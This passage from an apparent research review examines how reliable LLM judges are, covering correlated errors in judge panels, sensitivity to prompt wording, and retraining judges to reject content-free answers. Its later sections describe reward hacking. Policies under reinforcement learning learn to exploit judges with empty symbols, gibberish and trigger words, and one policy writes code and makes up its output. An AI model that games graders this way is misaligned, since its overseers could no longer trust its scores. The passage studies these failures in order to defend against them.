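These experiments contained no planted cues, and each model judged its own solutions. A model may repeat the same misunderstanding when it solves a problem and when it checks the solution, so its bias could be larger than an outside judge's. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to answer order and similar preferences would also show up as bias, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. Researchers could test this by adding a cue to the incorrect solutions and measuring p² and p(1 − p) with and without the cue.

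### Panels of different judges

If a judge keeps making the same mistakes, votes from another model may help more than further votes from the first. Buvanesh and colleagues found some support for this when other models scored solutions written by Qwen3.5-4B. Replacing Qwen's own scores with those of gpt-oss-20b reduced ranking error from 0.17 to 0.07 on mathematics problems and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. That gain probably came mostly from gpt-oss-20b being a better judge.

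The comparison with a weaker replacement is more relevant to panels. On programming, Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same squared bias as Qwen3.5-4B (0.17 against 0.18), but the two models disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Only Qwen was right on 6.2% of all pairs, and only Gemma on 7.7%. Judges with similar bias can therefore make different mistakes, although these two were both right or both wrong on the other 86% of pairs.

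Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people provided labels, and the most common label counted as correct.

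For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.391. A formula that Kish developed for survey sampling converts it into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. The first five provided 1.96. With the same correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

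The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

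The overlap changed little when the prompt was reworded or the label order or temperature was changed. Step-by-step prompting raised the average correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy. On RewardBench, the panel had 1.99 effective votes and was 92.7% accurate, while its best member was 95.5% accurate. Except for one unstable method, more elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent votes.

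There are two reasons not to dismiss panels on this evidence. First, Kohli could identify the best judge only because the correct labels were available. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main task, so the panel was about 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Second, the items were unusually ambiguous by design, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, more than on the full set but still far from nine.

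*SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping products. Together they provided only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Error correlation averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding another family was more useful than adding another prompt. In Kohli's panel, however, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, so choosing judges from different developers does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

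Neither of those experiments tested whether a panel improves on an already strong judge at rubric scoring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score of several judges with the score of the most accurate member and found no clear gain. It also examined 83 items that the decision model Jev got wrong with high confidence. On 82 of them, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer. This agreement might mean that a few of the reference labels are wrong, but it leaves very few errors for a panel to correct.

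When judges share a tendency to accept bad answers, their majority vote has the same tendency. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias and found that ordinary majority voting was not enough to overcome it.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the most direct test, because they planted cues. They formed one panel from the larger model in each of five families and another from the smaller models. A third panel, Strong, had only three members: Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these for their agreement with human raters, resistance to cues, and opposing biases.

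The Strong panel was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive than most individual judges, so choosing members based on their known biases worked better than choosing the larger or smaller model from every family. Apologies and answer order still affected the Strong panel's judgments. All three panels agreed with human raters about as well as the best single judge, or better.

The members' individual results help explain why. With responses from two different models, Llama 3 70B and Command R Plus favoured the first position, while Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second about as strongly. Opposite biases can cancel over a whole benchmark, but two of the three judges still favour the first answer. The bias towards apologies was harder to balance. When the responses were otherwise identical, Llama's net preference for the apologetic copy was 66 points and Claude's was 46, while Command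 R Plus was almost neutral at −2. Nine of the eleven judges in the study preferred the apology in that test. Only Command R clearly preferred the copy without it, by 49 points, but adding Command R to the panel would also have added its strong position bias on identical responses.

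## Rewording the judge's instruction

Repeated votes from one judge all use the same instruction, so they can't show whether a different wording would change the verdict. An evaluator could equally well ask "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." or "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." If the verdict depends on which version the judge receives, a benchmark score partly reflects the evaluator's phrasing.

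Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this dependence for 25 judges from eight developers. Their benchmark has 880 items with human labels, in four tasks:

- factuality: is a statement true? (250 items, YES or NO)
- coherence: how well does a summary hold together? (250 items, 1 to 5)
- relevance: which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19? (250 items, A or B)
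- preference: which of two chatbot responses is better? (130 items, A or B)

The researchers wrote five instructions for each task and gave each judge every item under two of them, leaving the item unchanged. Each judge received both prompts twice, so it gave four verdicts per item. All the judges ran at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which rejects that setting. They turned reasoning off where the provider allowed it.

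### Subtracting the judge's own noise

Hosted models sometimes change their verdict on an identical prompt, so disagreement between two wordings mixes the effect of the wording with noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of agreement:

ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two verdicts match. A negative ΔJSS means rewording reduces agreement. The figures below give that reduction as a positive number.

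Suppose a judge outputs YES with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other. The chances that two verdicts match are:

across wordings: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

first wording twice: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

second wording twice: 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Repeat agreement averages 0.70, so rewording lowers agreement by 0.04. With two labels, the expected drop is always the squared difference between the two probabilities of YES, here (0.9 − 0.7)². Squaring makes moderate shifts, like this 20-point one, look small. At temperature zero, though, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the drop is roughly the share of items whose verdict changes with the wording.

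The expected loss is above zero whenever the wording has any effect, so testing it against zero is not very informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues also test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

Like a flip rate, the measure does not reflect whether the verdicts are right. It also assumes that the two instructions in each pair are equivalent. An automatic check showed that they specify the same labels with the same meanings, but nobody independently confirmed that the 40 pairs are equivalent. The published wordings are so similar that the risk seems fairly small.

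### The cost on four tasks

The table leaves out any judge whose repeat agreement on a task was below 0.90, for a reason that comes up later.

| Task | Judges | Average cost | Judges with a cost under 0.02 | Average clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0 | yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 4 | yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 6 | no |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 9 | no |

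The last column depends on how independent the judges are. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so results from three Qwen3 models are not independent evidence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated all the judges as independent, the average loss was significantly above 0.02 on every task. When they grouped the judges by developer, only coherence and factuality passed, and preference narrowly missed. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

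This does not show that judges are stable on the other two tasks. For 13 of the 24 judges on relevance, the test was too small to detect an effect of the size it measured.

Coherence stands out partly because its scale has five points. A slight shift in the judge's assessment can turn a 3 into a 4, whereas a slightly weaker preference for YES still produces YES. When the researchers tested this by merging ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average cost fell by about 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. That is only about 1.3 times the cost for factuality, though another cut-off might have given a different figure. The larger cost still applies when the full scale is used, although most of the changes were by a single point.

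The small effect of rewording on relevance could mean that judges are stable when they choose between passages. It could also mean that their preferences shift, but not by enough to change the choice between A and B. Such shifts might be visible with five labels instead of two.

The judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best judge matched the rounded average of three experts' ratings on 45.2% of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. If a judge can barely distinguish a 3 from a 4, it isn't surprising that small differences in the instruction change its choice.

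### The Qwen3 size ladder

Three of the judges belong to the Qwen3 family. A dash marks a result that the researchers left out because repeat agreement was below 0.90.

| Cost of rewording | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Relevance | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Preference | – | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Coherence | – | – | 0.272 |

Model size does not predict how much performance a judge loses to rewording here. The 14B model did best on relevance, the 32B model did better than the 14B model on preference, and the two were practically equal on factuality. With 250 items or fewer, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, so a small benefit from size remains possible. The results do make a large benefit unlikely between 8B and 32B, at least on factuality and relevance.

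The smaller models more often gave different answers to identical prompts, even at temperature zero. This casts some doubt on Li and colleagues' finding that reordering the rubric changed fewer of Qwen3-32B's scores than of Qwen3-8B's. They did not subtract score changes that would have occurred without reordering, so the 32B model's advantage may partly be lower noise. The two studies used different texts and possibly different hosting, so how much to correct for this noise is unknown.

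Differences between model families were much larger than those within the ladder. On coherence, rewording the instruction caused a drop of 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Llama's repeat agreement was 1.000 and Gemini's was 0.902, just above the cut-off, so some of Gemini's apparent stability may be noise.

### How noise hides sensitivity to wording

Noise can make a judge look more stable across wordings than it is. If a judge always outputs YES on an item under one wording and always outputs NO under another, its repeat agreement is 1 and its agreement across wordings is 0. The measured effect of rewording is the difference between the two, which is 1. If noise makes the judge give its usual verdict only 80% of the time under each wording, repeat agreement falls to 0.68 and agreement across wordings rises to 0.32. The measured effect falls to 0.36, even though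 rewording still reverses the judge's usual verdict.

Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both by sending each prompt directly to the model and by running the model inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model work through tasks on its own. The harness sent items in batches of 50, and the researchers could not set the temperature when using it.

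| Task | Access | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | direct | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.044 |
| Factuality | harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | direct | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Coherence | harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |

Over all four tasks, the loss from rewording the instruction was 40% to 86% smaller in the harness. This does not show that the harness made the judge more robust, because the judge's coherence ratings matched across wordings only 56% of the time in the harness, down from 79% without it.

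This is why the main results leave out judges with repeat agreement below 0.90. The rule only partly solves the problem. On factuality, the harness run would have passed with a repeat agreement of 0.910, although its cost was less than a quarter of the direct run's.

If the noise had been spread evenly over the items, it would have lowered the factuality cost only to about 0.036. The measured cost was 0.010, which suggests that the noise fell mainly on borderline items, where wording also matters most. With 250 items, though, chance could explain some of that gap. A low cost is therefore convincing only when repeat agreement is close to 1.

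### Mistakes in the earlier versions

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers examined it. Its 75 items were described as coming from public benchmarks but were written directly into the program. That version also had two faults that affected the results in opposite directions.

One flaw in the original test made judges look too stable. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always output A would look perfectly accurate and stable. Twelve of the 13 judges did output A on every relevance and preference item. Most of them still did after the researchers reversed the order in half the pairs, which the researchers took as proof of position bias. But in the rebuilt benchmark, which included several of the same models, no judge chose A more than 60% of the time, so a fault in the original test probably caused the constant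 A answers.

The other fault made judges look unstable. One factuality instruction asked whether the response contained errors, so YES meant the response was wrong. A judge that graded an item correctly under both wordings would answer YES to one and NO to the other, and the software counted this as a disagreement. With this instruction included, the flip rate was about 37% for all 13 judges. Such different models were unlikely to share a weakness to the same degree, so the uniformity helped the researchers recognise the mistake.

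In another superseded version, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested only three judges, all from Anthropic. The three behaved alike, so the researchers concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that claim after testing 25 judges. On coherence, the most and least sensitive judges differed by 0.270, while a typical judge's sensitivity varied by 0.146 between tasks.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults. At one stage, the program assigned instruction pairs according to whether the answers were correct, so the label could be predicted from the wording. The researchers now check how well simple rules score without any judgement. Always choosing the first answer is right 50.0% of the time on both pairwise tasks, and choosing the longer answer is right 48.2% of the time on relevance and 50.8% on preference. Choosing the passage that shares more words with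 the query is right 54.0% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

### Lowering the temperature can increase the effect of wording

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a larger effect than JudgeSense found on its two pairwise tasks. It tested two judges on ten questions, giving 20 cases, and ran each prompt 20 times per case. The second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases, but it also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

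Some of the five changes may also be noise, since the answers were close in quality. If a judge prefers answer A 60% of the time, two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt will have opposite majorities in about 19% of cases. The experiment had no second batch with the original prompt, so it can't show how many of the five changes the new prompt caused.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of wording from noise more thoroughly. It describes two hypothetical judges that each choose answer A half the time. One picks at random under every wording, while the other always picks A under half of the wordings and always picks B under the rest. The two look the same with one verdict per wording, so telling them apart requires repeated runs of each wording.

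Their experiments test every wording with the answers in both orders and repeat each combination several times. They measure the effect of wording as the average squared distance between each wording's verdict probabilities and the average over all wordings. If there are many wordings and verdicts are first averaged over both answer orders, this measure is close to the average JudgeSense cost of switching between two wordings.

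Estimating those probabilities from a few runs inflates the result, because even identical prompts produce slightly different samples. With K wordings, two answer orders and R runs of each combination, the expected inflation is

(K − 1) / (2KR) × noise

where noise is the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree. Feng and colleagues remove it by comparing only distinct runs, much as JudgeSense subtracts repeat agreement. As a check, they gave different labels to prompts that were in fact identical. With two runs per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005, close to the true value of zero.

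The correction can change which judge looks less sensitive to wording. In one comparison, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive than Gemma 3 before correction (0.025 versus 0.019) but less sensitive after it (0.005 versus 0.018).

The most useful experiment tested lower temperatures. Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings, with four runs of each combination.

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
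|---|---|---|
| Noise between identical runs | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Effect of wording, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Effect of wording, corrected | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Effect of answer order, corrected | 0.055 | 0.178 |

At temperature 0, the judge almost always gave the same verdict when the same prompt was repeated, but the effect of wording was nearly five times as large as at temperature 1. The uncorrected estimate of this effect was the same at both temperatures, because about 0.043 of it was noise at temperature 1. Raw agreement between wordings was even more misleading, since it rose from 57% at temperature 1 to 71% at temperature 0, which looks like an improvement in robustness.

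Lowering the temperature strengthens the judge's preference under each wording. If the probability of YES is 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, the JudgeSense cost at temperature 1 is 0.04. At temperature zero the judge always outputs YES under the first wording and NO under the second, so the cost is 1. But if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, as in the earlier example, the judge outputs YES under both wordings at temperature zero and the cost is 0. The average effect of lowering the temperature therefore depends on how many items there are for which the judge's preferred verdict changes with the wording.

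Gemma 4 31B also showed an increase, though a smaller one (0.014), and later tests with new items and new wordings confirmed the increase for both models. For Qwen3.6, the increase was about as large among 12 prompts that only rearranged the same five sentences. Two models are not enough to show that all judges behave this way. Still, JudgeSense ran nearly all of its judges at temperature zero, so it may report more harm from rewording than the same judges would show at a higher temperature.

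### Is sensitivity to wording an artefact of answer matching?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. They varied the prompts given to the models answering the questions and kept the judge's instruction fixed.

On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the usual software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options, rather than grading a written answer. Scored this way, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent between prompts, with the average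 rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The standard software for MATH already recognises equivalent formulas, and using a judge barely changed the rank correlation (0.959 versus 0.965). This supports the view that rigid matching caused most of the variation elsewhere.

Stable averages can hide changes on individual questions, though. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. At least one prompt changed whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions overall and on 48% of the hard science questions in GPQA. Rigid matching can't explain those changes, because people did the grading. Answers have more chances to change across 12 prompts than across two, so these figures aren't comparable with a flip rate between two wordings.

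Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that Hua and colleagues compared ways of scoring a model, whereas JudgeSense tests the scorer. This is a good answer, because replacing a rigid program with a judge removes one source of variation, but the judge's own instruction may add another. Hua and colleagues tried a second judge model, GPT-4o mini, and got almost the same results, but they did not reword the instruction. Their judges also had the correct answer to compare with, which the JudgeSense judges did not. So neither study shows how much rewording the instruction affects grading against a correct answer.

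A second part of the reply is weaker. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that their parsing is strict, so lenient matching can't inflate their estimates. But Hua and colleagues object to overly strict matching, and JudgeSense counts any verdict its parser can't read as a disagreement. If one wording produces more unreadable answers than the other, measured disagreement rises even when the judge's assessment stays the same.

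That happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance. The parser could not read 32.7% of its answers to one set of prompts and 12.2% to the other, perhaps because two of the five instructions did not require a single-letter answer. JudgeSense therefore does not treat the apparent drop of 0.158 as evidence about wording. The provider also flagged 24.7% of the model's relevance calls as refusals, although Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same medical passages. JudgeSense leaves refusals out of the agreement scores because they aren't verdicts.

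The problem was probably much smaller for most judges, but it is still a reason to publish the share of unreadable answers for each wording, particularly when the measured drop is only three or four hundredths.

### Stability under rewording and resistance to cues

A judge whose verdicts stay the same when its instruction is reworded may still be easy to fool. If it accepts a lone colon as a correct answer under both instructions, JudgeSense measures no effect of rewording on that item. The same is true of a judge that always picks the first answer. JudgeSense never adds a misleading cue to an answer, so its results can't show which judges would resist one.

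A change to the prompt can also make a judge much harder to fool without making its verdicts more stable under rewording. For example, removing the question made Qwen2.5-72B much less likely to accept content-free answers in mathematics, but this changed the information given to the judge, so it did not test equivalent wordings.

Feng and colleagues test each wording of the instruction with each answer order, so they can measure the average effect of each and whether the effect of order depends on the wording. For Qwen3.6 at temperature zero, answer order had about three times the effect of wording. In another of their tests, order was also the largest source of variation for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

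One comparison shows that changing the prompt can make a judge more stable under rewording while making a bias worse. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 either six paraphrased instructions or six prompts with worked examples. With the examples, the effect of wording fell from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but the effect of answer order rose from 0.098 to 0.167. Someone who tested only different wordings would have chosen the examples and ended up with a judge that depended more on answer order. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

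The bias also affects final decisions. Feng and colleagues combined four verdicts on each pair, from two wordings in both answer orders, and made no decision if neither answer had the most votes. Lowering Qwen3.6's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points but raised the share of two-against-two ties from 19% to 39%. In 905 of 929 such ties at temperature zero, collected over five sets of runs, the judge had picked whichever answer came first all four times, so the two wordings agreed and each answer got two votes.

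Whether the lower temperature helped therefore depends on how ties are scored. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if a tie counts as no decision and rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settles it. Given the uncertainty, neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point difference between the two rules is.

The instruction can also influence position bias directly. At temperature 1, adding a clause that favoured the second position shifted Qwen3.6's ties towards the second answer. A rewording that accidentally hints at a position could do the same, and anyone who tests the answers in only one order might mistake the result for ordinary sensitivity to wording.

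## Judges trained to ignore the cue

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject answers with no content. Unlike rewording an instruction, this training changes the judge's parameters. They tested the trained judges on the same ten strings and five benchmarks as those without this training, so the results can be compared with the effects of model size, prompting and voting.

### Building the Master Reward Models

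Zhao and colleagues started from a public set of 160,000 graded answers. Each example has a question, a reference answer, a response from Qwen2.5-7B and a YES or NO grade from Qwen2.5-72B. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. For example, one solution was cut to a sentence about needing to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labeled all 20,000 sentences NO, and none of the sentences matches a test string.

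The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs in a set of examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B for one pass over the combined 180,000 examples and called the resulting judges Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs. The 7B version accepted 0.1% of content-free answers on average and the 32B version 0.8%, compared with 12.6% for the 7B model without this fine-tuning.

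Ordinary grader training, rather than the 20,000 truncated solutions, accounts for up to 11.5 of the 12.5 points of improvement. Another group had already trained the same 7B model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, and that judge, Multi-sub RM, accepted only 1.1%.

I say "up to" because the trained judges also had a different prompt, which describes the solution as incomplete and shows only its final step. Running the untrained model with that prompt would show how much the prompt contributed. Comparing Multi-sub RM with Master-RM-7B avoids this problem because they share a prompt. The truncated solutions made almost no difference on four of the benchmarks, where Multi-sub RM was already at 0.1% or below. On NaturalReasoning they lowered the average from 5.2% to 0.7% and acceptance of a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%, so they also helped with strings that look nothing like an English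 sentence.

The labels in the ordinary examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two thirds of content-free answers. The student probably didn't learn this weakness because most of the responses were real attempts, which the 72B model grades well. Grader training doesn't always work this well, since Omni-Judge, a grader from another group, accepted 14.3% of content-free answers.

Master-RM-7B achieved its low rate while still accepting correct answers. Its kappa with human graders rose from 0.80 before training to 0.90, and its VerifyBench accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. If half of the VerifyBench answers are correct, a judge with that accuracy must accept at least 89% of the correct ones. Multi-sub RM did about equally well (0.91 and 95%), so the truncated solutions did little or no harm to ordinary grading.

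### Retraining compared with other changes

The table compares retraining with the other changes Zhao and colleagues tried, starting from Qwen2.5-7B with the standard prompt. Each figure is the percentage of content-free answers the judge accepted.

| Change to the judge | Average | Worst string on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Switch to Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning and five votes | 40.4 | 91.3 |
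| Remove the question | 1.9 | 22.2 |
| Train on ordinary graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Train on ordinary and truncated answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Removing the question gives an average close to that of retraining and requires no extra compute. But the judge still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH questions, and its true positive rate with that prompt is unknown.

Retraining also nearly eliminated the effect of size. The two Master-RMs differ by less than a point, with the larger one slightly worse, whereas the 7B and 72B models that were not retrained differ by 54 points. Nobody retrained the 72B model this way, but the 32B result suggests that a large judge need not be prone to accepting empty answers.

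### Training against cues in pairwise comparison

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried retraining two types of judge to ignore cues in pairwise comparison, where there is no reference answer. A generative judge writes its verdict, usually after some reasoning. A discriminative judge instead gives each answer a numerical score separately, and the answer with the higher score wins.

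Their Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR) is the harmful flip rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that a cue turns wrong. The test covers 12 cues, including length, a confident tone and attractive formatting. In one example, the wrong answer cites an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, to support its claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The test uses only nine of the cues for scoring judges, because the other three, including answer order, require a judge to see both answers at once.

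For the training data, GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers that prominently displayed a cue. The generative judges first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of examples, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict. The scoring judges learned to score the better answer above both the original worse answer and the new ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

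| Judge and training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Written verdict, trained without cues | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Written verdict, trained with cues | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Score, trained without cues | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 |
| Score, trained with cues | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

Here, ordinary training explains only 6 points of the generative judge's 16-point improvement. This differs from the result for content-free answers, perhaps because learning to match responses to a reference already teaches a judge to reject an answer that is just a colon, while learning which answers people prefer doesn't teach it to ignore a citation.

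After the cue training, the 7B judge had about the same BSR as much stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%). Both of those models were more accurate on pairs without cues, at about 84% compared with 72% for the retrained judge.

In the table, however, both judges trained with cues became more accurate when the cue was present, which is strange because a judge that ignored the cue should do about equally well either way. These judges may instead have learned that a cue marks the wrong answer, which was usually true in training and in most of the test. BSR can't detect this, because a judge that marks down every citation rarely flips from right to wrong when the wrong answer has the citation. Alternatively, the pairs with cues may have been easier, because Zhou and colleagues kept only rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the right answer.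 Putting the same cues on the right answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

The training also slightly lowered the generative judge's agreement with the correct labels. On four general benchmarks, agreement was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than after the same training without cues. These results come from training with one cue example for every four ordinary ones. Raising the share of cue examples to half lowered agreement further on all four benchmarks and did not reduce BSR.

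### Model size after the same training

Zhou and colleagues then applied the same procedure to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. BSR fell noticeably with size in the generative judges, but in the scoring judges it stayed low at every size, with only minor fluctuations. Accuracy rose with size in both types.

At 7B, the two types had similar rates (10.8% and 12.2%), so the scoring judges' advantage was probably limited to smaller models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on differences between scores focuses a judge on relative quality. Guessing may also contribute to the advantage, because a small generative judge that guesses has verdicts that are easy to reverse, while a poor scoring judge may still give similar numbers to similar texts.

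This series of model sizes can't show whether size protects an ordinary judge from cues, because every model in it had received the cue training. It also stops at 14B, so it can't rule out a rise at 32B or 72B. The two types of judge also differed in their training methods and in the cues they faced, so the contrast between them doesn't only reflect the difference between written verdicts and scores.

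### A better judge that failed as a reward

Neither group reports using its retrained judges to train a policy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* shows why that matters. Its researchers fine-tuned a 1.5B reasoning model on about 20,000 of the model's own gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that a rule-based checker had failed to recognise as correct, the model's true positive rate rose from 49% to 62% and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

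They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with the judge reviewing every answer that the rule-based checker rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 of the training questions as an independent check. The two sets of rewards agreed closely for about 450 steps. After that, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, as the policy began to exploit the empty symbols and gibberish mentioned earlier.

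With the fine-tuned judge, the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the untrained version of the same judge and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the benefit of adding a judge. The result was worse on science questions, where the policy scored slightly lower after training than before (35.9% versus 36.4%).

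A fixed test of empty symbols would have predicted this difference poorly. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the symbols and the untrained judge accepted 23.6%, yet the policy never exploited the untrained judge. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untrained judge's faults. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

A third judge, xVerify-3B, accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols. When it supplied the reward, its verdicts stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average throughout training. The researchers call it discriminative because it gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, but unlike the discriminative judges in Zhou and colleagues' study, it does not output a score. The Master-RMs also answer YES or NO directly, so this result is mildly encouraging for them, but it comes from a single run with a different judge.

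### Why a low error rate may not last

The false positive rate depends on the judge and on the wrong answers it sees:

false positive rate = Σ (share of wrong answers of type k) × (chance that the judge accepts type k)

A fixed test contains a set share of each kind of answer, but a policy in training produces more of whichever answers earn the most reward. Gupta and Joshi therefore distinguish errors that a policy can learn to trigger from random errors.

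Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer that contains a particular word and rejects all other wrong answers, and 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first. If each training step multiplies the odds of the word appearing by 1.1, the false positive rate passes 50% after 49 steps. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes 73 steps. A false positive rate ten times lower on the fixed test therefore delays this by only 24 steps. Real training is less regular, but the calculation shows why a low initial rate may do little more than delay the problem.

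Egashira and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker whose faults they controlled. In one experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. In others, it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start, so its progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi give the "python" model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker.

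A policy may never find a rare trigger. The collapsed run in Zhao and colleagues' study involved about 120,000 answers. A string that the policy initially writes once in a million answers would have had about an 11% chance of appearing in that run, unless training had made it more common for some other reason.

A policy will collapse onto a trigger only if the trigger also earns more reward than an honest attempt. Master-RM-7B accepted the test string that fooled it most often on 2.9% of questions, so a policy that solves 60% of them would lose reward by switching to that string. Collapse onto one of the ten strings therefore looks unlikely with this judge, except perhaps on questions that the policy almost never solves, and strings outside this set are the greater risk.

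Training judges on discovered faults can help during reinforcement learning as well as on fixed tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on strings found by an automated search. The fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused with the original judge. However, a new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

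One response is to repeat the search after each round of training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using models that score chat answers. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded, and a policy could train against the new models for three times as many steps without exploiting them.

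## How to design a comparison that can detect a real gain in robustness

The published comparisons disagree partly because of flaws that can make a judge look more or less robust than it is. The table lists the most common flaws and a control that exposes each.

| Artefact | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rejects nearly everything | Its false positive rate is low | Grade correct answers too, and compare judges at equal true positive rates |
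| Several settings change at once | One setting gets the credit for another's effect | Test every combination of settings |
| The parser finds no verdict in some outputs | Counting these as NO lowers the false positive rate | Log them, and use one token limit for all judges |
| Verdicts vary between identical runs | Noise hides sensitivity to wording, or passes for the effect of a cue | Repeat identical prompts |
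| Related models count as independent evidence | One family's quirk looks like a general rule | Group results by family |
| An average covers many cues | One cue that nearly always works disappears in it | Report the worst cue too |

### Strict judges and missing verdicts

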